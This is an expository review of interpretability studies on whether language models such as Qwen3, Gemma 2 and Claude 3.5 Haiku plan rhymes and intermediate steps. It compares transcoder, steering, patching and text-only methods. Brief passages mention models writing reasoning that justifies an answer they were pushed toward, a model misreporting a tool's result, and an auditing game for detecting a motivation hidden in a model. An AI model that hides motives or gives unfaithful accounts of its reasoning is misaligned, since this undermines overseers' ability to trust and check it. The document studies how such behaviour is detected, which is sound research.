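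## Repeating the rhyme experiments with transcoders on open models

Gemma 2 2B uses Texas as an intermediate step in answering the Dallas question, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but it seems to write the carrot couplet differently. Nainani and colleagues gave the couplet's first line to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which added "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes and fits the carrot, so someone who saw only the text might assume that both models worked the same way.

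The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find which features contributed to each word of the line. None of these features both represented a later word and passed their strict test for planning. Among the features behind "habit", one group responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, combining sound and theme at the end of the line.

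The same test did find planning when Gemma 2 2B wrote code. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python calls item 1. A feature promoting "1" was active at the word "sorted", several tokens before the model would write the number, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket without specifying the item. Since the test can detect planning in this model, its negative result for the couplet is more credible. But that result covers only one couplet, and the autoencoders may have missed a feature that mattered.

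### Planned nouns in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders that each approximate the MLP of a single layer, a simpler design than Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, but built attribution graphs much as Anthropic did.

The work on open models started with the choice between "a" and "an", which larger models get right more often. In the graph for "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 14B has features for "accountant" active at "is". These activate features for saying "an", the next word.

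To test this, the researchers set the planned-noun features to zero where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly. Zeroing the features made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it more likely. Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the models' choices.

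To test whether an "accountant" feature also raises the probability of "an" directly, the researchers changed the planned-noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through the features for saying "a" or "an". This is backward planning, although only one word ahead.

The circuits also help explain why the 4B and 8B models often fail. These models had far fewer active planned-noun features when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". Strengthening the active features greatly improved their choices. A tester who saw only the wrong articles might conclude that these models had no planning mechanism, but they had one that was often too weak to change the output.

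The researchers found something similar in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun. They wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then replaced the planned-noun features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. In Spanish, they found few planned-noun features, and changing them had little effect on the article.

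### A rhyme circuit that looks back late

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen traced back from the rhyming word in up to 100 successful examples per model. In one of them, Qwen3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models shared a recognizable circuit, which begins partway through the second line:

1. Features that respond to the approach of a line ending become active.
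2. These features cause some attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where features for line endings are also active.
3. The heads bring rhyme features from there, such as one for "-ayed", into the second line.
4. The rhyme features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word, and other features then end the line.

An attribution graph treats attention as fixed, so it can't establish the second step. The researchers tested that step by changing features in the models. Early in the second line, they strengthened the features for an approaching line ending, and models above 0.6B produced a rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. Sometimes the models produced several rhymes, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed those features instead, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets where they had always rhymed before.

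They also picked the five attention heads that depended most on these features and redirected their attention from the first line to the start of the text. This reduced rhyming too, but by less, so other heads probably contribute.

Most of the Qwen3 graphs contain only rhyme sounds until near the end of the line. Unlike the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, they therefore give little support to claim (b), that the model represents candidate words before the line begins.

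A few graphs for the larger models do contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while the models continued children's stories, and checked whether the wording changed to suit the new word. For example, one model continued "She saw a cat" with "in the night". But even with Qwen3 14B, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, made sense and had wording that seemed to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen call this local planning because it covers a short phrase rather than a whole line.

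### Steering Qwen3 toward another rhyme

If this circuit contains a plan, it is most likely in the rhyme features at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and injected rhyme features from a randomly chosen couplet in their place. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the new lines had the new rhyme. Qwen3 14B normally rhymes 60% of the time, but 40% is still high enough to show that the features affect the ending. Their automatic search for rhyme features missed some, which may have weakened the steering.

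In these two models, steering also changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did. These changes don't necessarily show planning, because a strong intervention could change the wording without making it fit the new rhyme any better.

To check whether the new wording suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model finish both versions. If the wording of the steered lines had led toward the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from those lines, but it did so about equally often from both.

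They also had the model finish the lines without steering. It returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines it had written under steering, compared with nearly 100% of the original lines. The researchers had used only couplets that already rhymed, so the original lines were almost certain to score close to 100%, and the gap doesn't necessarily mean they were better preparation for the original rhyme. A fairer comparison would use fresh unsteered lines, including ones that failed to rhyme.

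Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models plan their rhymes forward but show little backward planning. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so a model may acquire it only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions. Pretraining may also weaken the incentive to plan backward. The model always continues from the correct earlier words rather than its own, so preparing a line badly doesn't hurt its later predictions.

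### Steering smaller models at every token

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated a steering test by Lindsey and colleagues. They had steered Claude 3.5 Haiku at one token at a time in the carrot couplet and found an effect only at the line break. Jacopin used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B, with six publicly available cross-layer transcoders.

Small models rarely rhyme without help, so the prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. One prompt ended "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", injected a feature for "around", and measured how likely the model was to write "around" next.

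In Gemma 2 2B, the probability rose from about one in 20 million to 48%, but only when the intervention was at the final token of the prompt. In a similar test on Llama, it reached 85%. It stayed below 1% in all five Qwen3 tests, although the largest effects were also at the final token or the one before it. Steering at the line break had no effect in any of these tests.

An effect at the final token isn't good evidence of where a model chooses its rhyme. A vector added there can act directly on the next word, while one added earlier has to influence it through attention. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects at the final token, though these were usually far smaller. And the rhyme features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at that token, so the intervention pushed the model toward "around" without removing an existing plan.

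In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) originally described the final token as the planning site and the result as a replication of Anthropic's. Jacopin corrected this in a July 2026 revision, stating that only the pattern of a single effective position had replicated. Jacopin also withdrew evidence that rhyme features were active at the final token, because the software had read the activations from the wrong place. After the software was fixed, the features' values at that token were exactly zero.

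### Letting the model write the whole line

A model that only has to supply the last word has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin also cut the poems off at the line break before the fourth line. The models then wrote the whole line themselves while Jacopin steered them at that line break. The experiment produced 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without steering. The table compares those lines with the ones written under full steering, which suppressed the natural rhyme and injected another word:

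| Model and transcoder | Lines in each condition | Steered lines that began with the injected word | Lines ending in the new rhyme, unsteered | Lines ending in the new rhyme, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

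In Gemma and Llama, the injected word often appeared at the start of the line instead of the end. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

The increase from 21 to 38 in the first row is misleading, because some lines contained "around" at both the beginning and the end. Jacopin recounted without the lines in which the injected word appeared before the last word, and found 20 lines with the new rhyme without steering and 4 with it. This recount wasn't part of the original plan, but the original count doesn't support a planning effect either.

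The Qwen3 result is much less informative. The injected word appeared in only one of the 180 fully steered lines, so the intervention may have been too weak to redirect a rhyme.

When Anthropic injected "green" at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually put the word at the end of the line. Gemma and Llama mostly used the injected word immediately. Either these models don't store planned words at the line break, or Jacopin injected features that make the model output a word immediately, which would be the wrong kind for this test.

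### Replacing the activations at the line break

Patching avoids the problem of choosing the right feature. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each poem. While Gemma 2 2B wrote the fourth line of one poem, Jacopin replaced its activations at the line break with those from the other. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a success rate of about 1.4%.

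The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the last word. But replacing them had almost no effect on the rhyme. Without the patch, the model matched its own poem's rhyme in only 28% of lines, so even a perfect transfer might have produced the new rhyme only about that often, though that would still have been an unmistakable effect.

As in Ma and Rui's patching experiments, the model could still have taken the rhyme from the original last word, one token earlier. Jacopin's controls confirmed that patches designed to have no effect had none, but didn't include a patch that should have changed the rhyme, such as one at that last word. The result is good evidence that the line break can't override the last word in Gemma 2 2B, but it doesn't establish that the model waits until the end of the fourth line to choose a rhyme.

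### A boundary condition or a different mechanism

Jacopin interprets these results as a limit on the Claude 3.5 Haiku finding, not a refutation of it. On this view, planning at the line break may appear somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin also acknowledges that a plan could exist in a form the transcoders don't capture, and considers improvisation the simplest explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

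The experiments also differed from Anthropic's in several ways besides the size of the models:

| | Anthropic's experiments | Jacopin's experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | One with 30 million features | Six, the largest with 2.5 million features |
| How the researchers found rhyme features | Traced them back from a word the model wrote | Searched for features that promote rhyming words |
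| Suppressed features | Active at the line break | Inactive at the token where steering worked |
| Steering strength | Chosen for each experiment, with no figure given for this one | Eight strengths compared in the main tests |

The method of finding features probably matters most. A feature that promotes "around" may be part of the final step that produces the word, while a planned-word feature may be active much earlier and affect the output only through other features. To reduce the risk of missing such features, Jacopin also checked every active feature at the line breaks of one prompt per test. Features that promoted the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of lines. But the check classified features by the words they promote, so it could still have missed a plan.

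Jacopin writes that no software could draw attribution graphs for these transcoders on consumer hardware. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues had already drawn such graphs for Gemma 2 2B when they repeated the Dallas experiment. Someone with a larger computer could presumably trace the model's rhymes the same way, which would be a closer test of Anthropic's finding.

The results also depended heavily on which feature Jacopin injected. In one Qwen3 test, one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while another raised it nearly 34,000-fold. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only 0.9%, so the multiple alone is misleading.

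Model size probably isn't the whole explanation, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching it has almost no effect in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Training or architecture may matter as much.

Jacopin's earlier paper suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyme words became readable around the middle layers and remained so until the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, they appeared and then faded. The paper describes Gemma as committing early to a rhyme, but "early" refers to layers. A model could commit to a rhyme in its middle layers when it reaches the end of the line, without having planned that rhyme while writing the earlier words. The hypothesis about depth rests on only two models, which also differ in training.

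### Two tests of Qwen3

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in all 23 of their models, including the Qwen3 ones, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's. The findings on forward planning are consistent, since both teams could change the rhyme by steering at the end of the first line, but it's harder to see how the findings on backward planning are.

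Both teams removed the last word of a second line and had the model replace it, but otherwise they ran different tests:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First line while the model replaces the word | Hidden | Visible |
| Steering at that point | None | Toward the new rhyme |
| What they compare | How often the line's own rhyme comes back, against how often other rhymes do | How often the new rhyme appears after a steered line and after an unsteered one |
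| Result | Above chance in every model | About equal |

Maar and colleagues' main test measures whether a line's wording favors its own rhyme, whatever the cause. Hanna and Ameisen steer the model to change the stored rhyme, then measure whether the words before the ending become more suitable for the new one, which makes their test closer to backward planning as both papers define it.

The two results can both be correct, because a line like Qwen3 8B's "A vow once whispered fades into the night" would count toward Maar and colleagues' score whether the model had prepared the whole line, prepared only the last phrase, or only stayed on topic. Hanna and Ameisen's local planning features could produce such a last phrase without any plan at the start of the line.

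Part of the disagreement remains, because topic can't easily explain why Maar and colleagues' steered lines still led to the new rhyme once the first line was hidden and the steering was off. If that result holds for the larger Qwen3 models, their wording adapts to a steered rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen's test should have detected some sign of it.

Their test may be less sensitive because the first line is visible and the steering is still on. These give the model two strong, conflicting sources of rhyme information besides the wording of the second line, so a small effect of the wording could be hard to detect. But the new rhyme appeared in well under 100% of cases, so better wording could still have made it more frequent.

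The teams also steered differently, with Maar and colleagues using averaged activations and Hanna and Ameisen changing features. The averaged activations may have captured more of what the models store about a rhyme. If so, steering with them could have changed the wording more effectively.

Running both tests on the same Qwen3 lines would help settle this. A researcher could take the steered and unsteered lines from Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, hide the first line, switch off the steering and count how often each set led to the new rhyme. If the steered lines did so more often, the visible first line and continued steering had probably masked some backward planning. Repeating the count with two, three and four words removed would show whether the preparation went beyond the last phrase.

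### Why a good rhyme doesn't identify planning

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both found a rhyme for "grab it", but researchers found planned words at the line break in Haiku and no sign of planning in Gemma 2 2B. Qwen3 14B often rhymes by attending to the first line near the end of the second. Gemma 3 27B can take its rhyme from the line break, but larger models that also rhyme apparently can't. A successful rhyme therefore doesn't establish that the model planned it, since several mechanisms could produce it.

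The evidence for improvisation in Gemma 2 2B comes from one couplet and from the features that the tools happened to capture, and researchers still disagree about Qwen3. Even so, looking back at the first line near the end of the second can be enough to produce a good rhyme. Tests on Hanna and Ameisen's circuit show that Qwen3 models depend on this late look back, and the researchers ran those tests on couplets where the models had rhymed.

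A high rhyme rate over many poems might still be weak evidence of planning, if models that plan tend to rhyme more reliably. Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of planning rose with rhyming ability. However, in cases where a model rhymed reliably, the measures of how early planning began were largely independent of how well it rhymed. Planning earlier didn't necessarily help, and in some examples the model wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line reached a natural end.

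Even Claude 3.5 Haiku may have improvised some of the poems in which Anthropic found no planned words. We can't assume that a newer Claude model also stores candidate words at the line break just because it rhymes equally well.

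## Discovery and prediction: what looking inside added in practice

Text-only tests could have confirmed part of each finding, namely that a model chooses the words before a rhyme to suit it and that it combines two facts to answer a question. But somebody has to think of running a test, so it also matters whether anyone would have looked for planning in verse without the circuit tracing. Whether looking inside a model helps people predict what it will do is a separate question.

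### Was the planning a surprise?

Anthropic's researchers had set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan its rhymes. According to Anthropic's post for general readers, they expected a circuit with two parallel paths, one to make sure the last word made sense and one to make sure it rhymed.

In an online discussion of the result, one commenter found this expectation shocking, because models since at least OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had written verse that seemed to the commenter to require anticipating a rhyme at least a handful of tokens ahead. A member of the team replied that they hadn't doubted that models plan in general, but they had several hypotheses, and this kind of planning wasn't obviously the best one until they saw the evidence. The researcher added that specific mechanisms often surprise the team and later seem obvious.

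A good argument supports the commenter's reaction. A rhyming word has to fit the grammar and meaning of everything before it. Few words rhyme with "grab it", and a line written without planning for the rhyme would seldom reach a point where one of them fits. If a model keeps writing sensible rhymes, it is probably preparing for them, and a careful reader can notice this without special tools.

However, improvisation can work better than this argument implies. Gemma 2 2B ended its carrot couplet with "habit", and researchers found no sign that it had planned the word. A model that improvises can also keep extending a line until a rhyme fits. Maar and colleagues note that earlier poetry generators succeeded with relatively simple tools, which suggests writing a rhyming line doesn't take much planning.

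The claim about GPT-2 looks especially doubtful. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later tokens. The model may prepare that information for later use ("pre-caching"), or the information it needs for the next token may also be useful later ("breadcrumbs"). Experiments with a training method that removes the incentive to prepare for later tokens suggested that GPT-2 did little pre-caching, although larger models did more. The experiments covered ordinary text, so GPT-2 might still have prepared its rhymes, but they don't support the idea that it had to do so to write verse.

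The researcher's reply is stronger about the mechanism. Someone who expected the model to plan in some way hadn't predicted that features for "rabbit" and "habit" would be active at the line break, and hindsight makes it easy to confuse the two predictions.

But the team set out to show that planning was absent, so they must already have thought of it. Circuit tracing gave them evidence for a hypothesis they had considered less likely, along with details they hadn't predicted.

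### What researchers had already found

The best reply to a charge of hindsight would be a published test of planning in verse from before March 2025. Maar and colleagues describe the work by Lindsey and colleagues as the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation. The circuit result inspired their own regeneration test, which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. It was technically possible to run such a test on GPT-2 years earlier. Someone may have done so without attracting much notice, but the order of publication suggests that circuit tracing prompted the text-only work.

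Researchers did have text-only evidence of something like planning outside verse. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models pushed toward a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues cite this finding and argue that a model must be considering the answer before it writes the justification. The finding doesn't show that the model stores a plan, because the suggestion stays in the prompt and the model can return to it at every word.

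Earlier evidence also came from activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict several tokens ahead from a single token's activations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, they could match the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy. Ma and Rui cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. So by 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that language models prepare for later words.

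A researcher who knew about *Future Lens* could also reasonably have expected Claude to improvise its rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues didn't call their result planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later tested the two explanations on Gemma 2, using predictors for up to five tokens ahead. The features that did most to prepare for later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that helped with the next token. The paper presents this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, at least in general text.

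The Dallas finding was less of a discovery in this sense, because the idea of an unstated intermediate step was already familiar. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had looked for bridge entities inside models a year earlier.

### Could someone have guessed the planning hypothesis?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that bears on whether the planning hypothesis was hard to think of. They described four behaviors that Anthropic had studied with natural language autoencoders, including the completion of a rhyming couplet, but left out the causes. They asked two Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each, and had a judge check where the published cause appeared.

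| Behavior | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in poetry | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answering in the wrong language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

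Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a description of the behavior was enough to suggest each cause. They chose models whose training data ended before Anthropic published the autoencoder paper in May 2026, but Anthropic had announced the poetry result in March 2025, so the training data may have included it. Poetry is the only case where the newer model's first guess was right more often, as we would expect if its training data contained more discussion of the result, though ten samples are too few to be sure. Repeating the experiment with a model trained entirely before March 2025 would be a better test.

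Even a perfect score would show only that planning is easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues argue that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than coming up with them. That fits the couplet, where the team considered both planning and improvisation and wrongly favored improvisation.

### Does a claim of planning require internal evidence?

Later papers seem to disagree about what evidence is necessary. Ma and Rui say latent planning might be "entirely invisible to behavioral evaluation", so behavioral tests may underestimate it. Hanna and Ameisen argue that claims of latent planning must rest on causal evidence, so that researchers don't use the term too broadly. Maar and colleagues propose "much simpler techniques" than Anthropic's.

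Much of the disagreement arises because the groups are arguing against different things. Hanna and Ameisen object to studies that find information about later words in a model's activations and treat it as a plan. They aren't objecting to text-only tests, some of which, such as the one with matched first lines, are also causal experiments. But text-only tests can't show that a model meets their full definition, which requires a representation inside the model.

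Maar and colleagues object to the cost and complexity of transcoders, but most of their alternatives still require access to activations. Only the regeneration test on unsteered lines works from text alone. Their results are therefore good evidence that researchers can study rhyme planning without a transcoder, but much weaker evidence that they can study it without internal access.

Ma and Rui's phrase is too strong if it covers all planning that affects what a model writes, because text-only tests can detect a plan that changes the earlier words. It does fit the question their experiments address, which is where the model keeps the plan.

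Jacopin originally claimed that transcoders were necessary, but the July 2026 revision limits the claim to the six other methods tested. In Gemma 2 2B, those methods, including ordinary steering and patching, never produced the target rhyme, while steering with transcoder features did. Ordinary steering could change an answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, so it didn't fail on rhymes simply because the method was broken. However, Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes in small models with averaged activations. The successful steering in Jacopin also acted just before the model wrote the rhyme, so it wasn't good evidence that transcoders are necessary for detecting a plan.

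Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, emphasize intervention. They argue that the graph for the Dallas prompt was only a hypothesis until the researchers tested it with the California swap, which could have shown that the explanation was wrong. They add that testing the real model reduces the problem of relying on a substitute network but doesn't remove it, because the features still came from the transcoder.

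They also compare the transcoder's problem to that of behavioral tests. Different sets of features might imitate the model's MLP layers equally well, so a good imitation doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses a unit for "Texas".

### Testing whether internal access improves predictions

Understanding why a model behaves as it does should help someone predict how it will behave when the prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to evaluate tools that read activations. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds unexpected behavior and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. It doesn't test rhymes, two-hop questions, or circuit tracing.

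In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). The code adds the two numbers in a way that lets results exceed "max", but the model described "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the names caused the error.

To find such cases, the researchers took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behavior that occurred in at least 30% of the responses and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it. An agent running on the same model then tried about 10 to 15 edits per behavior, with 30 new responses for each edit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same yes-or-no question for every response. A judge then scored how well the experiments supported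 the explanation, and the researchers kept investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10.

They turned each edit into a claim that it would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out the cases in between, where sampling noise could easily have produced the wrong label. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had picked those edits as worth trying.

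For Gemma 3 27B, this produced 4,433 claims. The researchers kept those with a concrete mechanism and balanced the numbers of true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then removed claims whose result didn't recur when another agent repeated the edit, and claims where the edit had changed several things at once, leaving 1,294.

A predicting agent received the conversation, the behavior, how often it occurred, and a description of the proposed edit. It had to give the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

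- An activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per request.
- A sparse autoencoder, which lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a description of each feature.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

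| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, and for the unfiltered set of claims. Allowing more requests didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings.

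### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did influence the agents' predictions. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, each tool reversed 8% to 16% of the yes-or-no predictions, mostly to a prediction that the edit wouldn't matter. With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

In one example, the autoencoder's description misled the agent. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers. The name "xqc" fits that description, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had noticed where the name came from.

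The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. The tools added little because the agent could usually see both items in the conversation.

The researchers let the agents read activations but not change them. Steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict, so the rule is sensible, but it excludes the kind of evidence that made the rhyme and Dallas findings convincing. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, and that recovering it may require access to the model's weights or circuits. Agents given an attribution graph might therefore predict better, but nobody has included one in this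 evaluation.

Anthropic had reported better results from a different kind of test, an auditing game in which an investigator tries to discover a hidden motivation that researchers have trained into a model. On a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, investigators with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The causes in CHIVE are already in the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in motivation can appear in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, which makes it easier to notice.

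Like the hidden motivation, "rabbit" and "Texas" don't appear in the prompt, so a tool that reads activations may reveal more about them than about the parameter names in randomNum. But it might not improve predictions much, since a person could guess both words from the prompt. To measure the benefit, researchers could ask agents to predict the endings of many couplets, with and without a description of the activations at the line break.

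In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for the company's safety reports, which use similar tools. They note that the behavior in those reports is often more sophisticated, and that people need the tools most where they can't check the answer by editing the prompt. The result doesn't show that the tools are useless in such cases, but in their view it does mean that causal claims based on reading activations should count only as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them.

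### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model could use information about its own activations, it might answer questions about itself better than outside observers could. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits. They trained each model on 23,944 examples of its own behavior, and trained a copy of the other model on the same examples.

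The outside model predicted just as well in both cases. Training improved the predictions, apparently by teaching the models about typical behavior rather than giving them access to their own internal states. This makes it less likely that asking a model for its planned rhyme would reveal a stored plan, although the models were small and the questions weren't about verse.

### What the methods cost

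The available figures measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Method | Preparation | Work for each new question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling text after prompt edits | None | About $1–2 in fees for CHIVE to investigate one behavior |
| Patching | None | Ma and Rui used 20 samples for each of five pairs of lines, at each layer and token |
| Steering | Maar and colleagues averaged activations over 85 first lines per rhyme family, though fewer often worked | Generate lines with the vector added |
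| Circuit tracing | Days on an expensive GPU to train a transcoder for a modest-sized model | A few hours of a researcher's time per prompt |

The CHIVE figure excludes the cost of running the model under study. Most of the money pays for Claude Opus to design and check the experiments, so an investigator who already knew which edit to try could spend much less. The researchers also found that a cheaper model could run successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price.

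Ma and Rui describe training transcoders as "effectively a second training run". That seems exaggerated for the modest-sized model in Maar and colleagues' estimate, since training a language model from scratch usually takes far more than a few days on one GPU. Researchers can also reuse transcoders that others have published. Jacopin ran the experiments on a single consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory by using transcoders that other people had trained.

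Human labor is harder to share. Only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried gave them satisfying insight, so each useful graph probably takes more than the few hours needed to understand it. Šekrst and Geld conclude that this kind of work doesn't scale to models that people use billions of times a day. Spending a few hours may be reasonable for a question about one couplet, but text-only tests and simple interventions are much more practical for measuring how often a model plans across thousands of poems.
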